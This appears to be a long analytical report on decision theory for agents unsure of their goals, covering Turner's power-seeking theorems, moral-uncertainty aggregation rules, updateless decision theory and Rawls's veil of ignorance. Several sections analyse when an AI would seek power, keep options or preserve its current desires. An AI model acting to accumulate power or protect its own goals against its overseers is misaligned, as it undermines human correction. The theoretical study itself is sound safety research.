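The detour reduces a patient agent's reward very little. Suppose it adds one step to the route to either of the two outcomes that both actions can reach. With rewards between 0 and 1, the delay lowers reward by at most 1 − γ per step, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If the third outcome is best, an agent that took the direct route gets only the second-best of three independent uniform draws. The best draw averages 3/4 and the second-best 1/2, so the loss is 1/4 on average.

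As γ approaches 1, the detour therefore loses almost no reward in two cases out of three and gains 1/4 on average in the other. Its expected advantage is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. An agent that will learn its goal after the first move should take the detour, even though the direct route will probably turn out to have been slightly better.

Turner and colleagues explain that the probability of being optimal measures "median" optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. More precisely, whether one action is better than another under most goals depends on the median difference between their values. Suppose that under three equally likely goals, going left is worth 0, 1 and 2, and going right is worth 1, 2 and 0. Both actions have a median and a mean value of 1, but right is better under two of the three goals. Its advantages over left are 1, 1 and −2,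 which have a median of 1 and a mean of 0.

A median is attractive because one extreme number cannot dominate it. If the −100 in the fork were −10, right would still have the higher expected value, but its advantage would fall from 11.6 to 2.6. An agent unsure how bad its worst outcome is should therefore be unsure how much its options are worth.

Counting the goals for which each option is optimal can also miss a good option. The Sokoban agent that waits to see a box's colour would push the box at once if it already knew the colour, so waiting is optimal under neither of its two possible goals. Yet waiting is the best choice for a patient agent that doesn't yet know which goal it has.

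### Comparing goals on different scales

Calculating an average over goals requires a common scale, but counting the goals for which each choice is best does not. Suppose an agent has three equally likely goals. Going right is worth 1 more than going left under two of them, and going left is worth 10 more under the third. The expected value of going right minus that of going left is (1 + 1 − 10)/3 = −8/3, so the agent should go left. If we rescale the third goal so that going left is worth only 0.5 more, the difference becomes (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5, so the agent should go right.

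Both versions of the third goal represent the same preferences, so the behaviour of an agent certain of that goal could not show which version is correct.

Within one orbit, this problem has a natural solution. All members have the same list of rewards, so an agent with no information that distinguishes the states has no reason to give a unit of reward more weight under one member than under another.

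Goals from different orbits have no common unit. One goal might assign 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, and another might assign 9, 10 and 11 to three states. An agent could give equal importance to a difference of 1 under each goal, or to the gap between each goal's best and worst states.

In many cases, however, the agent doesn't need to decide. If it has an exchangeable prior and will learn its goal at J, then in every orbit, going right in the fork is worth at least as much as going left. Multiplying all the rewards in one orbit by a million changes how much more going right is worth, but it cannot make going left better. The same is true wherever the futures on one side contain a copy of those on the other and the agent learns its goal after the first move.

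Scale does matter when orbits disagree. In the earlier choice between being able to discard one of three outcomes and being able to boost one, discarding is better by 0.2 when the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, and boosting is better by 0.1 when they are 1, 0 and 0. If the agent gives each orbit credence 1/2, discarding is better by 0.05 overall. Multiplying the utilities in the second orbit by 3 makes boosting better by 0.05. Scale can matter even in the fork if the agent's beliefs are lopsided, because some of its possible goals may favour left more strongly than others favour right.

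Sometimes the agent's designers decide how a gain under one objective compares with a loss under another. In Turner's model of an AI that learns its objective later, the AI maximises expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. The designers set the comparison when they write those objectives as numbers, perhaps without meaning to.

### The most likely goal and the most likely option

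Philosophers have studied the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Many of their rules are designed to avoid comparing units, and an agent unsure of its goals could use the same rules.

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) recommends acting on the theory one finds most credible. Its main argument is that this rule gives consistent choices over time without comparing units between theories. But the rule gives little help to an agent with an exchangeable prior, because all members of an orbit are equally probable. If an option is permitted whenever at least one of the theories tied for most credible permits it, the rule permits both left and right in the fork.

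Which theory is someone's favourite also depends on how she divides up the theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe someone with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory. When she notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3, the rival becomes her favourite. Gustafsson and Torpman would treat two theories as one if she is certain that she will never face a choice on which the theories disagree.

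MacAskill and colleagues reply that this divides moral views too finely. Someone might have credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions oppose it.

Under a simple alternative called My Favourite Option, the agent chooses the option most likely to be right. Of all the rules, this is the closest to the count in the power-seeking theorems. Its great advantage is that it needs no common scale and doesn't depend on how finely the goals are divided.

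Its choices can go round in circles, though. Take the two rotated gambles over A, B and C from earlier and add a third rotation. One of the three outcomes has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and all three possibilities are equally likely (worked here):

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second gamble | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Third gamble | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

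The second gamble is better than the first if B or C has the reward, the third is better than the second if A or C has it, and the first is better than the third if A or B has it. An agent that never learns its goal and always chooses whichever gamble is more likely to be better would pay a small fee for each exchange. After three exchanges, it would be back to its original gamble and have paid three fees. Its expected reward from each gamble is 1/3, so it has no reason to exchange one for another.

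Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote among the members of an orbit, and note that the majority can have different members in different comparisons. In the three gambles, a different two thirds forms the majority in each comparison.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly object to My Favourite Option because it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose two theories are equally credible. Option A is right under the first theory and extremely wrong under the second, and option B is the reverse. Option C is slightly wrong under both. C seems the sensible choice, but My Favourite Option rules it out because it has no chance of being right. Waiting in Sokoban is a similar compromise.

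A defender of counting goals can reply that "extremely wrong" and "slightly wrong" have no meaning when comparing theories that share no unit. This reply is somewhat persuasive for moral theories and for goals from different orbits. It is much weaker for goals within the same orbit, because they share a unit that the count leaves out.

### Averaging over moral theories

An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues think that an agent who can compare units of choiceworthiness across theories should maximise expected choiceworthiness. This is the moral counterpart of maximising expected utility over possible goals.

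They argue that uncertainty about morality should be treated like uncertainty about anything else. Moral truths may be necessary truths, as mathematical truths are, but we can still calculate expected values when we are uncertain about them. For example, someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π and thinks each digit equally likely should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 if it is 7, even though the digit could not have been different.

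The main objection is that different goals lack a common unit. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives the example of total utilitarianism, which counts the sum of people's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which counts the average. If one unit of average well-being matters only as much as one unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism will make almost no difference to most choices. Any other exchange rate seems arbitrary.

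Some moral theories only rank options and give no meaning to the distances between them, so an agent cannot average them. Reward functions avoid this problem because they assign numbers. An agent unsure of its reward function lacks only a way to convert the units of one candidate function into those of another.

### Giving every goal an equal say

One way to set the exchange rates between goals is to rescale each goal so that its best option has a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. This method, called range normalisation, is a variation on a principle from the philosopher Ted Lockhart. It treats goals equally in the sense that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for each goal.

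The result depends on which options are in the comparison. Suppose the agent has credence 2/3 in goal P and 1/3 in goal Q, which assign these values (worked here):

| | Left | Right | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal P | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Goal Q | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

If only left and right are available, right scores 2/3 and left scores 1/3. Adding the third option, which is best under neither goal, reverses the choice. The range of P grows from 1 to 10, so right's advantage over left under P shrinks to 0.1. Left now scores (2/3 × 0.9) + 1/3 = 0.93, and right still scores 0.67.

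Variance normalisation rescales goals so that the variance of the options' values, their average squared distance from the mean, is the same for every goal. It uses all the options, whereas range normalisation uses only the best and worst. The rationale is that two equally credible goals should be equally far from a goal that values every option alike. In the example, the choice favoured by variance normalisation also switches from right to left when the third option is added.

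Equalising variances has the further problem that duplicating an option changes how much weight each goal gets. In the fork, a goal that assigns 1 to A and 0 to the other options has the same variance as one that assigns 1 to B and 0 to the others. If we split A into eight identical spots, the variances become 0.16 and 0.09 (our calculation). To equalise them, we must give each unit of reward under the goal that favours B a third more weight than under the one that favours A, though neither goal has changed. We can avoid this by weighting the options so that the eight spots together count as much as the original A, but then we have to choose the weights. Gustafsson considers MacAskill and colleagues' proposed weighting ad hoc.

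When theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory and adds the results.

The Borda rule takes into account each theory's whole ranking of the options. In one example, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, call for a retrial or acquit. Her credences are 0.35 in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 0.34 in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 0.31 in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Convicting is the option most likely to be right, but the Borda rule chooses the retrial, which all three theories rank first or second.

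Choosing the option that wins every one-to-one comparison would also give a retrial here. But with any voting method that always chooses such a winner when there is one, becoming more confident in a theory can change the choice to something that theory ranks lower. The Borda rule avoids this.

However, like range normalisation, it is sensitive to additional options. In the example with goals P and Q, right wins when compared only with left. Adding the third option produces a tie. Adding a fourth that also ranks below left under P and between left and right under Q makes left win. Listing more ways of doing something bad can therefore change which good option an agent chooses.

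With only two options, range normalisation, variance normalisation and the Borda rule all pick the option that is more likely to be better. If an agent applies any of them to the first move in the discounted fork with −100, it goes left, since left wins by 62 to 50. If it instead normalises the rewards over all five states, every member of the orbit gets the same scale, and the agent goes right because right's expected value is higher by 11.6. The second method seems preferable here, because the first removes differences in size that the agent could already compare.

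### When the agent learns only a little

Gustafsson later rejected the rule he had defended with Torpman. His new argument concerns agents that will receive some evidence before they choose, and it doesn't depend on comparing units across theories.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of two theories, S and T. It will soon hear an argument that raises its credence in one of them to 0.6, and it will then choose between a risky option and a safe one. The options depend on which theory the argument supports:

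| Theory supported | Option | Value under S | Value under T |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | risky | 5 | 1 |
| S | safe | 4 | 4 |
| T | risky | 1 | 5 |
| T | safe | 4 | 4 |

After either argument, the risky option is best according to the more credible theory, so an agent that follows its favourite theory always takes the risk. If S is true, the argument supports S with probability 0.6, and this plan has an expected value of (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The figures are the same if T is true. The agent therefore knows in advance that, whichever theory is true, its plan has a lower expected value than always choosing the safe option.

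My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and both kinds of normalisation lead to the same plan, because the agent has only two options each time. The stakes in this example oddly depend on which argument the agent hears, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated version in which they don't.

The problem disappears if the agent learns enough. With conclusive evidence, always taking the risk would be worth 5 under either theory. The risky plan is worse only when the agent's credence after hearing the argument is below 3/4. So an agent in the fork that learns its whole reward function at J can act on it, but an agent that receives only a hint still needs a good rule for choosing between B and C.

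An agent that maximises expected value avoids the worse plan even if its exchange rate is arbitrary. Let one unit under T count for k units under S. When the argument supports S, the agent takes the risk only if k is below 1/2. When it supports T, the agent takes the risk only if k is above 2. Since k can't meet both conditions, an agent with a fixed k never takes the risk both times (calculated for this report). An arbitrary exchange rate may be hard to justify, but an agent that refuses to adopt one can do worse according to every goal it considers possible.

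The agent could also compare whole plans before it hears the argument, choose one and follow it afterwards. Range normalisation and the Borda rule would then favour always choosing the safe option. Gustafsson rejects this solution because the agent's choice would depend on options that are no longer available, and because he sees no reason why a plan chosen before the argument should determine later choices.

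## What would an updateless agent commit to before learning its goals?

Unlike Gustafsson, some decision theorists think an agent should stick to a plan it chose before seeing the evidence, even after it has seen it. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best before it makes any observations, and it doesn't revise that judgement as observations come in. But if its own goal is among those observations, it isn't obvious which goal it should have used to judge the policy.

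### Choosing a policy in advance

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads loses $100 by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, but would refuse to pay once the coin had landed heads.

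Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposes an algorithm that avoids this conflict. Its designers give it a list of programs that might describe the world and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. When the algorithm receives an input, it finds everything in the programs that depends on its output for that input, including a predictor's forecast. It then returns the output with the best overall result. Heads and tails both keep their original weight of 1/2, so the agent pays.

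An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, as ordinary updating would. The evidence changes which action the policy prescribes, but not the standard the agent used to choose the policy.

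McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the theory compactly, following a correction that Wei Dai published in 2010. Let f be a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and let M(f, E) be the probability of a history E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

and when it receives an input X, it returns f(X). The utility function U is there from the start, and the agent never learns anything about it.

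Researchers have written little about what happens when U is itself uncertain. The closest work is *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which studies agents that become aware of possibilities they had never considered. It leaves open whether such agents should be open-minded about their values too. LessWrong's topic page of the same name, last edited in May 2026, lists only that post and two by Abram Demski. A commenter on the newer of Demski's posts, *Geometric UDT* (2025), suggests that uncertainty about values reduces to uncertainty about the correct prior, if we treat a claim about the correct values as one more proposition about the world. That makes the question easier to state but doesn't tell the agent how to score its policies.

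### Two ways to score a branch

Suppose an agent in the fork will learn its reward function at J, and let p(R) be its prior probability for each reward function R. What it does at J can depend on what it learns, so its policy has one branch for each R. Let V(R, R′) be the value, by the standard of R, of what the policy does in the branch where the agent's goal turns out to be R′. There are two natural ways to score the whole policy (worked here):

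- own-goal scoring: Σ p(R) V(R, R);
- average-goal scoring: Σ p(R′) Σ p(R) V(R, R′).

Own-goal scoring evaluates each branch by the goal the agent has in that branch, while average-goal scoring evaluates every branch by the prior average of all the goals, whatever the agent has learned by then.

Under own-goal scoring, the branches share a first move but don't affect one another afterward unless there is a predictor or some kind of trade between them. Without either, the agent does best by pursuing whichever goal it learns it has. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in random order, it should go right and settle in the better of B and C, for an expected reward of 5/3, compared with 1 for going left. An ordinary agent that expected to learn its goal at J would do the same, so updatelessness doesn't change the best policy here or the value of keeping options open early.

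Under average-goal scoring, each of the three terminal states is worth 1, its average reward over the six orders. Every policy therefore scores 1, just as it does for an agent that never learns its goal. The agent will learn at J which state it prefers, but this scoring gives that information no value, so any lasting penalty for going right, however small, would make it go left.

With a lopsided prior, the two scores can favour different moves even when going right carries no penalty. Suppose the agent has credence 1/2 that A is best and divides the rest equally between B and C. The expected rewards are 1.25 at A and 0.875 at each of B and C, so average-goal scoring favours left. Own-goal scoring favours right, because going right is worth 1.5 to an agent that will learn its goal at J. If the average-goal agent reaches J with a prior that slightly favours B over C, it will settle in B even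 after learning for certain that C has the higher reward.

Own-goal scoring departs from ordinary planning when predictors are involved. Suppose, with the same six equally likely orders, that a predictor asks the agent to settle in C whenever B is better than C. Whenever C is better, the predictor adds 5 to the agent's reward at every later step if the agent would have agreed to settle in C had B been better. The better of B and C averages 5/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so agreeing is worth (1/3 + 5/3 + 5)/2 = 3.5, compared with 5/3 for refusing. An agent that has just learned that it prefers B would refuse if it planned from that point on, while an updateless agent would go to C. This calculation weighs a loss under one goal against a gain under another, so it also needs a common scale for the two.

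### Discovering a goal or acquiring one

Both scores let the agent stick to its original plan, so wanting consistency over time is no reason to prefer either. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers another motive for updateless behaviour, something like cooperating with one's past self. On that view, the right score depends on what the past self wanted.

Own-goal scoring fits an AI that starts with a probability distribution over its designers' possible objectives, because the AI is trying to serve the true objective, not to collect reward under the false ones. It also fits a person who hopes to find out what is worth wanting. In both cases, the goal the agent learns later is the one it was already trying to serve.

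An agent that already cares about several things in fixed proportions, and expects to be altered to care about only one, might well bind its later self to keep serving the mixture. Average-goal scoring describes what this agent would want. But it knows its goal and expects to lose it, unlike an agent that has yet to learn its goal. Armstrong's badly designed cake-or-death agent treated learning its goal as if its goal were being changed.

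A third motive is fairness towards the agents one might have been. In *Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) considers the proposal that agents should keep to an idealised trade agreement based on a prior over all possible values, without updating on the fact that they exist with particular ones. To see the appeal, suppose an agent is equally likely to end up valuing cakes or statues, and will be able to make either one of the item it values or ten of the other. Under average-goal scoring, with one cake worth as much as one statue, making ten of the item it doesn't value scores 5 in either case, while making one of the item it does value scores 1/2 (this report's calculation).

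Armstrong objects that an agent that has always valued cakes gains nothing by making statues, because the cakes it would receive in exchange belong to a branch that never happened. In counterfactual mugging, an agent could have profited by committing before the toss, but no agent can commit before it exists, so it is always too late to insure against having had other values. He allows that the deal may still be worthwhile if a large network of agents enforces it, or if the agent thinks it may be a simulation run before the values were settled. And if the other worlds are real and the agent cares about what happens in them, the deal is ordinary trade with distant partners.

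The timing objection doesn't apply to an agent that exists before it learns its goal, because it could sign the agreement early. But it would still need a reason to sign. If it only wants to satisfy whichever goal is its own, cakes made in the branch where it values statues are worth nothing to it. So the agreement appeals to an agent that already cares about both goals, or that accepts fairness between possible selves as a value in its own right. The introduction to Armstrong's series, *Acausal trade*, sets such veils of ignorance aside, warning that allowing them might reduce the whole subject to maximising one universal utility function.

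Agents that know their goals can reach a similar compromise through trade. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argues that if agents across a vast universe reason alike, each does best by serving the whole distribution of their values, so an agent's own values should affect its actions only slightly. That conclusion depends on the other agents existing and reciprocating, and an agent that merely has several possible goals has no such partners.

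### How much should it forget?

Being updateless about everything causes problems that have nothing to do with goals. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a predictor who returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying forever. The paper also describes a prior that gives a 50% chance to a "Lizard World", whose inhabitants richly reward agents for planning in the ordinary way. An updateless agent with that prior would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, no matter how sure it became that it lived on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior will contain many possibilities of this kind, and an updateless agent never stops taking them into account.

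Demski's remedy is to let the agent update on some things. Suppose we had narrowed the prior that humans would endorse to two candidates, and one of them would lead an AI to catastrophe. We would want the AI to find out which candidate was right and use it, rather than keep compromising between them because it started at 50–50. If uncertainty about values is a kind of uncertainty about the correct prior, the same argument supports letting the agent update on its goals. This extends Demski's point, since the thought experiment assumes that the human utility function is already known, but the extension seems natural.

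In *Geometric UDT*, Demski proposes a compromise that treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the fallback is the policy of an agent that updates normally. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. When the hypotheses are about the agent's goals, the fallback is to pursue each goal once the agent learns it, so options keep their value unless another arrangement is better for every goal. In the one-sided offer at J, the goals that prefer B lose 4/3 on average and gain nothing, so they would reject the deal. If the predictor also made the mirror-image offer, each side would lose 4/3 and gain 5, and both would accept (worked here).

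### Resolute and sophisticated planners

Gallow studies a related choice between planning once and planning at every step. A resolute agent compares complete contingency plans at the start, picks the best and sticks to it, even if abandoning it later would have higher expected utility. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting what its later self will do and choosing the best first step given that prediction.

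In Gallow's example *Pay for Ignorance*, Sia wants only paperclips. She will be able to hand over one paperclip, and a reliable predictor has already given her 100 if it predicted that she would. Before that, she can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow supposes that Sia chooses whichever act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. Once she knows the prediction, she will keep her paperclip, because handing it over would no longer be evidence that she received the 100. A sophisticated Sia foresees this, so she pays the 90, then hands over the 1, and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia pays nothing at the first stage, hands over the paperclip as planned, and ends up with 99.

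A resolute agent, unlike an updateless one, is bound only by plans it has actually made. Gallow points out that a resolute Sia who started at the second stage, already knowing the prediction, would keep her paperclip. An updateless agent would hand it over, because it follows the policy that is best from the earlier standpoint, even if it was never in that position. Resolute choice therefore gives an agent that starts out knowing its goals no reason to honour bargains between the goals it might have had.

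In *Take or Wait*, Gallow's game of daily prizes, a sophisticated Sia will probably wait because she will probably like a later prize more. If her possible desires follow Gallow's normal distributions, a resolute Sia will probably wait too, because only one of her many plans takes the first prize and all the plans leave equally little to chance. Each takes the first prize only if she likes it most, so the two are equally likely to wait.

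Gallow gets a similar result for keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between two outcomes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them, even if she might care about the change for its own sake. As in the fork, one option leads to a single outcome and the other leads to a choice of two. If all three resulting worlds have the same continuous distribution of utility, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

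### Options without survival

Gallow's Russian roulette case shows that an agent can favour further choices without favouring survival. According to Gallow, a sophisticated Sia is likely to play the first round, which carries a 1/6 chance of death, though she is less likely to play than a resolute Sia.

Suppose the game has at most two rounds, so Sia can stop at once, play once and then stop, or play twice. Let the five possible results (safe at once, dead in round one, safe after one round, dead in round two, alive after two) have independent, normally distributed utilities with the same mean and standard deviation. Stopping at once then has the highest expected utility with probability 0.36, so she plays with probability 0.64 (calculated for this report). If the three plans were equally likely to be best, she would play with probability 0.67. Stopping at once is slightly more likely to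 be best than either other plan because its result is certain. Contrary to Gallow's remark, resolute and sophisticated planning agree in this version, because the best choice after she survives round one is also the best choice to include in her plan beforehand.

These figures are an observer's predictions about an agent that knows what it wants. An agent that doesn't know would also prefer roulette if it will learn its utilities after the first move. Stopping at once is worth the mean. Playing is worth about 0.44σ more (worked here), because it gives the agent a 5/6 chance of reaching the next decision fully knowing its goal. So the agent should play, and under own-goal scoring an updateless agent would commit to playing.

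The calculation is sound, but it starts from a very odd prior, which treats dying in the first round as no worse, on average, than surviving. Hardly anyone who is unsure what they value would assume this, and an agent that can do nothing once it is dead will usually have some evidence about how bad that would be. Still, the example shows that the value of having options can't by itself explain why an agent would protect its life. The agent needs a reason to think that death closes off more options than the alternatives do, or is worth less.

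### Behind the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in it or what they want from life. Since they can't ask for whatever serves their particular aims, they ask for "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which Rawls supposed a rational person wants whatever else they want.

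The idea resembles instrumental convergence, but Rawls's people will discover their aims when the veil lifts, while they still have the goods. The power-seeking theorems don't establish that a goal-ignorant agent will do the same. This later discovery makes opportunities worth having. If people had to spend their whole income before finding out what they liked, they would have much less reason to want a large one.

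The main objection to primary goods is that they don't serve all aims equally. Thomas Nagel complained that they suit people with individual projects better than people whose idea of a good life depends on a certain kind of shared society. In the fork, someone for whom A is best gets nothing from a choice between B and C. Amartya Sen added that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A wheelchair user may need more income than others to get around equally well, so people with the same share of goods can have very unequal options.

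John Harsanyi had already used a similar device in the 1950s. He asked which society someone would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and concluded that they would choose the one with the highest average utility. This score can differ from average-goal scoring because it values each person's life by that person's own tastes. The two agree if everyone has to accept the same outcome, but letting people choose for themselves adds to Harsanyi's average.

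Suppose six people value A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, each in a different one of the six possible orders. Giving everyone A yields an average satisfaction of 1, while letting each person choose between B and C yields 5/3. Under Harsanyi's rule, the choice is therefore worth providing even if doing so reduces each person's satisfaction by up to 2/3. Under a rule based only on the worst-off person, the reduction could be up to 1, because the lowest satisfaction is 0 if everyone gets A and 1 if everyone can choose (worked here). Rawls favoured a rule of the second kind, though he applied it to shares of primary goods, not satisfaction.

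Harsanyi thought that kind of rule was absurdly cautious. He argued that someone who always planned for the worst case would turn down a good job in another city because the plane there might crash. Rawls objected to averaging, arguing that people behind the veil have no grounds for assigning equal probabilities, and that averaging lets one person's gain make up for another's loss as if they were the same person. Harsanyi's average also needs a common scale for different people's utilities.

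The complaint about separate people is much weaker for a single agent unsure of its goals, because only one of its possible goals is its own and the other branches contain nobody who could lose out. The complaint about probabilities still has force, because it is the old objection to the principle of indifference, which also applies to an exchangeable prior.

### Rivals for the same options

Income and wealth also differ from the terminal states of the fork in that one person's share can reduce another's. Suppose n identical agents share a resource worth 1. Each can pay c to try to grab it. If nobody does, each gets 1/n. Otherwise, those who grab divide it equally and the rest get nothing. Here is what one of ten agents receives when c is 0.05 (worked here):

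| What the other nine do | This agent grabs | This agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| None of them grabs | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| All of them grab | 0.05 | 0 |

Each agent does better by grabbing, whatever the others do. But if all ten grab, each still has a 1/10 share and loses 0.05 by grabbing. In general, if n agents all grab and each loses c by doing so, each ends up with 1/n − c instead of 1/n.

The same thing can happen with options. Suppose ten agents are at the fork, each expects to learn its goal at J, and only one of them can go right. Going right is worth 5/3 and going left is worth 1. If they draw lots, each can expect 1 + (2/3)/10, or about 1.07. If they all compete on equal terms and each loses 0.1 by competing, each can expect only about 0.97, which is less than if they had all gone left without competing. An agent with no competitors should have been willing to give up as much as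 2/3 to go right.

The 2021 theorems don't cover this situation. They assume one agent in an environment with fixed transition probabilities, which can include rivals only if their behavior in each state is fixed. Going right may be optimal for two thirds of each agent's possible goals when that agent is alone, but the agents can't all go right.

An updateless agent that knows its rivals run the same program should hold back, because they will choose the same policy it does. It would compare 1/n − c, its payoff if they all grab, with 1/n, its payoff if they all hold back, and ignore the possibility of grabbing alone. Few real rivals are this similar, however. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant asks whether two AIs would cooperate if they were designed by different people and couldn't see each other's code, and admits to being confused about the answer.

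Rivals can also push an agent to commit too early. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and can either dare or swerve. One driver, Alice, loses 10 in a crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if she dares and the other driver swerves. The other driver can predict her policy, and a normal opponent will swerve if she is committed to daring, so she does well to commit before thinking any further.

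Now suppose Alice has overlooked the possibility of a crazy opponent, who dares no matter what Alice does. When she sees the other car keep coming, the possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she ignores it and dares. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given it at the start, and swerves if the answer is more than 1/10. But a normal opponent who foresees this can dare to make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal by the agent's revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would accept some exploitation.

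An agent that is still learning its goals would be vulnerable in much the same way, since a rival could try to persuade it that it never wanted the contested resource. Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded if it expected to acquire preferences it doesn't now endorse. In the fork, an agent that closed its mind about its goals before reaching J would be safe from such persuasion, but it would have to guess between B and C, which would reduce the value of going right from 5/3 to 1.
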